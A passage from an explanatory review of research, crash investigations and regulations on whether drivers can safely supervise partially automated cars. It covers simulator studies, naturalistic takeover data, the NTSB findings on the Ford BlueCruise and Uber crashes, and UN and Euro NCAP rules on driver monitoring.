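| Variation in steering angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.36 s | 2.44 s | 2.64 s |
| Time looking at the quiz | 62% | 56% | 55% |
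| Usefulness rating (−2 to 2) | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

After manual or supervised lane changes, drivers reached their hardest braking sooner and steered more smoothly. They also spent less time looking at the quiz between lane changes. However, the smallest time to collision did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that drivers were safer.

Drivers started braking latest after supervised lane changes. Dillmann and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have been confused about what the car would do. If so, sharing the work with the car can make drivers wait because they are unsure what it will do.

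Lane changes let drivers practise without an alarm. In an earlier experiment, Dillmann and colleagues used four takeover requests in a 13-minute ride to keep drivers in practice, and found a significant benefit only when drivers also had to keep their eyes on the road. They worry that repeated alarms would make people less sensitive to a critical one.

These results are only indirect evidence about a first failure, because every driver had practised the same emergency beforehand and most faced it three more times, always with a request to take over. Drivers also found the lane changes less useful the more they had to do themselves, so buyers might prefer a car that does everything.

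### Letting the person drive and the computer act as backup

The most radical design change would be to have the person drive and the computer intervene only when needed. People are poor at watching a machine for a long time, whereas boredom doesn't affect a computer. The driver would also keep practising driving skills.

Cabrall and colleagues compared this idea with supervised automation in their simulator. Cameras tracked the driver's eyes. In one version of the backup, the computer took control and slowed the car whenever the driver looked away for too long. In the other, it did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Drivers encountered the same tree and motorcycle, neither of which the computer could detect.

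Drivers supervising the automation failed to respond in 16 of 52 encounters with an obstacle (31 per cent). When the computer acted as backup, drivers failed to notice or try to avoid an obstacle in 3 of 102 encounters (3 per cent). Drivers with the backup also looked away for 54 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those supervising the automation.

But drivers with the backup still hit an obstacle in 45 of the 102 encounters. In 19 of those collisions, they were trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the computer, and in another 18 the system malfunctioned. The 12 people who drove without any automation did the same number task and hit nothing. The experiment supports keeping people in charge of the driving, but not with this backup, which should have let drivers who were already steering keep control.

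The backup was less intrusive when its activation also depended on the danger ahead, controlling the car for 17 per cent of the time instead of 56 per cent. Drivers who could see when it was active were more satisfied. Cabrall and colleagues also tried hiding the backup's status so that people would not rely on it. This made no measurable difference, but each drive lasted less than three minutes, which was hardly long enough for people to learn to rely on the backup. Over months, they might notice that it takes over to keep them safe when they look away.

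### Staging failures to keep drivers ready

If drivers respond better after a failure, one option is to stage harmless failures from time to time. Drivers in Russell's study were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road after the surprise event, whatever training they had received. They also paid less attention to texting and the video. Because each driver had only one surprise event, the study doesn't show whether they would have responded faster to a second one.

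One drawback of staged failures is that drivers may learn to assume the next failure is also a drill. If a car stages one failure a week and has one real failure a year, 52 of its 53 failures will be drills. Drivers may also learn that the car corrects itself, as it did after the lane drift in the Volvo experiment. A drill would therefore have to require a response from the driver, which makes it harder to stage safely in traffic.

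Alarms with no visible cause may be especially harmful. Russell and colleagues describe a 2007 simulator study by Lees and Lee that compared false alarms with unnecessary ones, which were triggered by a real event that turned out not to be dangerous. Drivers complied more with the unnecessary alarms, and only the false ones reduced trust. Drills may therefore be better when something on the road justifies them, such as a vehicle merging ahead.

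Unreliable alarms can also make drivers more careful. In a 2003 experiment by Bliss and Acton, which Russell and colleagues also review, drivers whose collision alarm was right only half the time responded to it less often than drivers whose alarm was always right, but they checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving and had fewer collisions. Doubting an alarm may therefore make drivers safer if they respond by checking the road, though it puts them in danger if they ignore the alarm.

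A drill may be meant to lower drivers' trust somewhat, but the effect may not last. Kraus (2019) reports in *The More You Know* that trust falls after a takeover or malfunction, then recovers as the car drives without error. Telling drivers about such events beforehand prevents the fall. A carmaker that explains its drills to avoid annoying customers might therefore remove some of the wariness the drills were meant to produce.

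Researchers have mostly followed drivers for only a few minutes after a failure or false alarm, so they don't know how long any extra watchfulness lasts. Russell's drivers stayed more attentive for the remaining five trials of the session, and DEKRA measured its drivers' extra attention over ten minutes. Most of the Volvo drivers had taken their class between a day and two weeks earlier, and more than a quarter crashed. Skill with routine takeovers can last longer, since the Nottingham commuters improved from day to day over a week. None of these researchers stopped the practice, waited a few weeks and then tested whether drivers could still notice a failure without an alert.

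## What do the findings imply for supervising partially automated cars on public roads?

Drivers can supervise a partially automated car well enough in most situations, but they are a weak safeguard against a rare failure that comes without an alert. Most takeovers on public roads are planned and uneventful. Most of the fatal crashes that US investigators have examined involved inattentive drivers, and current rules are better at detecting them than drivers who look at a hazard and do nothing.

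### Most real takeovers are the driver's choice

The sudden failure that researchers stage after a long, uneventful drive is unusual in everyday driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using partial automation on ordinary trips. The cars either ran openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai, or used it to record the carmaker's own system. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the automation switched off.

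| What was happening | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Changing lane | 2,581 | 16% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Staying in lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In about 60 per cent of the takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lane or stopping for a light or sign. These manoeuvres don't require anything to go wrong with the car, and drivers usually know about them several seconds ahead.

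Wang and Zhou then looked more closely at 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, probably because pressing the brake usually switches the automation off. The lead therefore shows the order of events but doesn't measure how far ahead the driver was thinking.

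Drivers may have started some or all of the other third of these takeovers, because a driver can cancel the automation with a button and then brake. The data do not show whether the driver or the car started each one, but a smaller sample suggests that it was usually the driver. Of 308 takeovers in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, 209 began with the brake, and only 12 had no recorded pedal or steering input.

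Few of the takeovers were close calls. In 142 (4 per cent) of the 3,662 takeovers with usable data on the vehicle ahead, the time to collision fell below two seconds during the five seconds after the automation switched off. But when drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off, because braking takes time to build up and slow the car.

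Drivers in this dataset took over about six times per trip on average, so most were well practised at switching the automation off. But choosing to take over for a junction gives a driver no practice in noticing when the car has missed something.

The dataset can't show how often drivers miss a hazard, because it contains only takeovers. The drivers may also be unusual. Many volunteered their recordings, and people who install driver assistance software themselves probably know more about its limits than most car owners do.

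One result suggests that these drivers did not simply wait for the car to act. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to drivers' behaviour after they took over, then used it to predict how a person would have braked just before the takeover. When the car's closing speed, relative to the distance left, was higher than the model predicted, drivers were more likely to take over. They may have been comparing the car's braking with their own. But including the difference from the model improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, and the model describes average behaviour, not what any one driver expected.

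### Three fatal crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and recommends changes but cannot make rules. Its March 2026 report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system.

In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) at night hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds, but neither he nor his car braked or steered.

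A camera tracking the driver's eyes recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

- 1.4 seconds at the central screen, then 0.4 at the road
- 1.6 seconds at the screen, then 0.4 at the road
- 1.0 second at the screen, then 0.2 at the road

The driver had been following directions to a charging station. The system had alerted him to look up 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. It gave no alert in the last five seconds because it did so only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and its timer restarted whenever he looked at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds.

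Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because mistaking a sign or bridge for a vehicle would cause needless braking. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this, so even a careful reader would not have learned of it.

Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. A car ahead had swerved around the Hyundai shortly before. The driver did nothing in the last five seconds before the crash, although the eye-tracking system recorded her as looking ahead the whole time.

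This crash looks very much like those on the Swedish test track, but there is also evidence of phone use and drinking. An image from two seconds before the impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the system recorded a person looking at a phone there as looking at the road. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. The car did not register a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, and it did not brake.

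NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the third crash, in which an Uber test vehicle with a paid safety driver killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The automation was meant to do all the driving but was still under development, so the safety driver had much the same job as a driver using partial automation.

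Uber had given the operator three weeks of training, and she had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. According to records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The automation had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her correctly. Uber had designed it to rely on the operator to brake in an emergency.

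### First failures or inattention?

All three records show inattention, but none gives a history of earlier failures, so they don't show whether this was the first time the automation had failed while the driver was using it. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the Uber operator knew her route well. Investigators could not establish how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise. Those first two drivers' experience fits the idea that people stop watching a system that usually works, but three crashes without a comparison group can't show that experience made them less attentive.

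The San Antonio crash also differed from the test track, where the obstacle came into view at the last moment. A witness had steered around the Honda, but probably at least five seconds before the Ford arrived. In Philadelphia, the car stored only two seconds of sensor data from before the crash, too little for investigators to tell how suddenly the Hyundai had come into view.

Crash records may also be a poor way to identify drivers who see a hazard and wait for the car to respond. Without the image of the phone, the eye-tracking data from the Philadelphia crash would have looked the same as data from a sober driver who saw the Hyundai and expected the car to brake. Investigators would need to ask the driver what they saw and expected, but neither Ford driver gave the NTSB an interview.

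### What rules and ratings assume about the driver

UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers partial automation in countries that apply UN vehicle rules, including EU members. According to the suppliers' association CLEPA, the regulation keeps the driver fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

UN rules now allow the car to do more. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, a note from the UN body that oversees the rules, records the adoption of a new series of amendments to Regulation 171. Cars will be able to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), an article by ETSC, a European road safety group that opposes the change. Norway's representative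 at a UNECE meeting welcomed the stronger driver monitoring requirements but had reservations about bringing driver assistance so close to automated driving.

Regulation 171 assumes that people can supervise well while doing less of the driving, provided the car monitors them. The evidence only partly supports this. Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent the crashes, and driving hands-free seems to make people slower to notice the car drifting out of its lane.

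For conditional automation, UN Regulation 157 is based on the assumption that a driver may look away but will respond to a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may start to stop itself ten seconds after the request. The assumption that drivers will respond fits the evidence better, at least for hazards that the car detects, because every driver in the Swedish experiments responded to the request, although a few took ten seconds or more.

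Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests driver monitoring in more detail. NTSB summarises Euro NCAP's current criteria and compares them with the monitoring in the Ford crashes.

| | Ford system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 s in any 30 s |
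| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met the Euro NCAP criteria would probably have warned him again. Another warning might not have changed the outcome, since he had already gone back to looking at the screen after two alerts.

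These criteria still treat looking ahead as a sign that the driver is ready to act. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed would have met them in the last few seconds before impact. Euro NCAP partly makes up for this by testing the car too. Its October 2025 protocol includes scenarios in which a vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle two or three seconds away, much like the test on the Swedish track. If the car brakes by itself in that situation, the driver doesn't have to realise in time that they need to act.

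The United States has no comparable federal requirements. As of March 2026, carmakers had to report serious crashes in which partial automation had been on within the previous 30 seconds, but no federal standard set out how well a car must monitor its driver. The NTSB recommended that the safety regulator, NHTSA, require monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how carmakers should design these systems. Without such measures, federal policy in effect relies on drivers to supervise and lets carmakers decide how to make sure they do. The two Ford crashes show that this can fail badly, because the monitoring system classed both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before the crash.

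US crash reports are also too incomplete to show how often supervision fails. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford learned about the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum, two weeks after it happened. The NTSB therefore thinks differences in reporting explain part of the gap and that the database misses many crashes.

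### What happens when failures become rarer

Better automation can make drivers worse at catching failures and still reduce crashes. Suppose that every failure the driver misses causes a crash:

crashes from missed failures = number of failures × chance that the driver misses one

The numbers below are invented. The newer car fails a tenth as often as the older one, but its driver is twice as likely to miss a failure. The last column shows what happens if a faulty software update makes the newer car fail as often as the older one, before drivers have had time to become more careful.

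| Invented figures, per 100 million miles | Older car | Newer car | Newer car after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that need the driver | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the driver misses one | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Crashes from missed failures | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Crashes the driver prevents | 900 | 80 | 800 |

Crashes fall from 100 to 20 because failures become ten times rarer and the chance of a miss only doubles. A doubling is plausible, since collisions and near-collisions with the barrier in the Munich experiment were about twice as common among drivers whose car had been faultless, though that difference could be due to chance.

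The result reverses if drivers' chance of missing a failure grows by a larger factor than the number of failures shrinks. Suppose drivers of the older car missed only 1 per cent of failures, which would cause 10 crashes. The newer car would crash 15 times if its drivers missed 15 per cent, even though it fails a tenth as often.

Drivers can't miss more than 100 per cent of failures, which limits how much worse they can get. Someone who already misses 10 per cent can become at most ten times worse, which would just cancel out a tenfold improvement in the car. If drivers missed real failures as often as they hit the object on the Swedish track (28 per cent), any car that failed less than about a quarter as often would have fewer crashes, even if its drivers then missed every failure. Making the car more reliable is therefore most likely to increase crashes when drivers start out attentive and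 the car improves only a little.

These figures are per mile, so total crashes also depend on how much people use the automation. If owners of the newer car used it for five times as many miles, missed failures would again cause 100 crashes. But those miles would replace manual driving, which also leads to crashes. If manual driving caused 50 crashes per 100 million miles (also an invented figure), switching to the older car's automation would double the crash rate, while switching to the newer car's would cut it by 60 per cent. This assumes that missed failures are the only cause of crashes with the automation on.

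Even when crashes fall, drivers become worse at catching the car's failures. Drivers of the older car catch 90 per cent of its failures, and drivers of the newer one catch 80 per cent. This matters little as long as the newer car stays reliable. After the faulty update, however, it has 200 crashes, twice as many as the older car had with the same number of failures. A carmaker that relies on drivers to catch its mistakes would therefore need them most after a long reliable period had left them less prepared to take over.

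### Should a person be the backup at all?

Some researchers think that people should not be the backup for highly reliable automation. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that the Uber operator was bound to lose vigilance after so many routine runs, and criticises the NTSB for naming her failure to monitor as the probable cause. In his view, terms such as "automation complacency" wrongly locate the fault in the person's mind. The NTSB also accepts that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation, citing decades of research across several industries. If so, telling drivers to try harder is unlikely to solve the problem.

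One way to avoid relying on a human backup is to build cars that don't need a driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN adopted its first regulation for such cars on 24 June 2026. The other way is to let the person drive and have the car step in when needed, and the Tempe crash offers some support for this. The Uber vehicle was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on and ideal sensors, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

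The case for supervised automation is that a driver doesn't have to catch every failure, because the car, the driver and the emergency brakes together only have to be safer than a person driving the same car manually. Most of the Volvo drivers avoided the object, and the drivers Wang and Zhou recorded usually intervened before a situation became critical. Better monitoring should also catch many drivers who look at a phone or a screen. The NTSB wants Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding, but it does not call for a ban on partial automation.

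There is little evidence yet that supervised automation makes driving safer overall. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study in which BMW and Nissan cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. This suggests that crash-avoidance features may provide most of the safety benefit that people credit to partial automation. The result doesn't show that partial automation is dangerous, and the newest cars in the study were 2019 models, older than the hands-free Fords.

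Much of the disagreement is about whether the three layers fail independently. If the car misses 1 hazard in 1,000, the driver misses 1 in 5 of those, and the emergency brakes miss half of the rest, only 1 hazard in 10,000 leads to a crash. These figures are invented too, and multiplying them is valid only if each layer's chance of failing does not depend on whether the others fail. In the Ford crashes, the layers were probably not independent. The cruise control and the emergency brakes relied on the same radar and camera, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the brakes to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. Drivers also don't expect to meet a stationary vehicle on a quiet road at night. If all three layers tend to miss the same hazards, the share of hazards that lead to a crash could be close to 1 in 1,000.

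Stronger driver monitoring would help with only one of these layers. Making the layers less dependent on one another would also require emergency brakes that work when the rest of the automation has missed the hazard. NTSB notes that a recent US standard for automatic emergency braking covers stationary vehicles, highway speeds and darkness. Cars that meet it should depend less on the driver in the situation in which three people died in San Antonio and Philadelphia.
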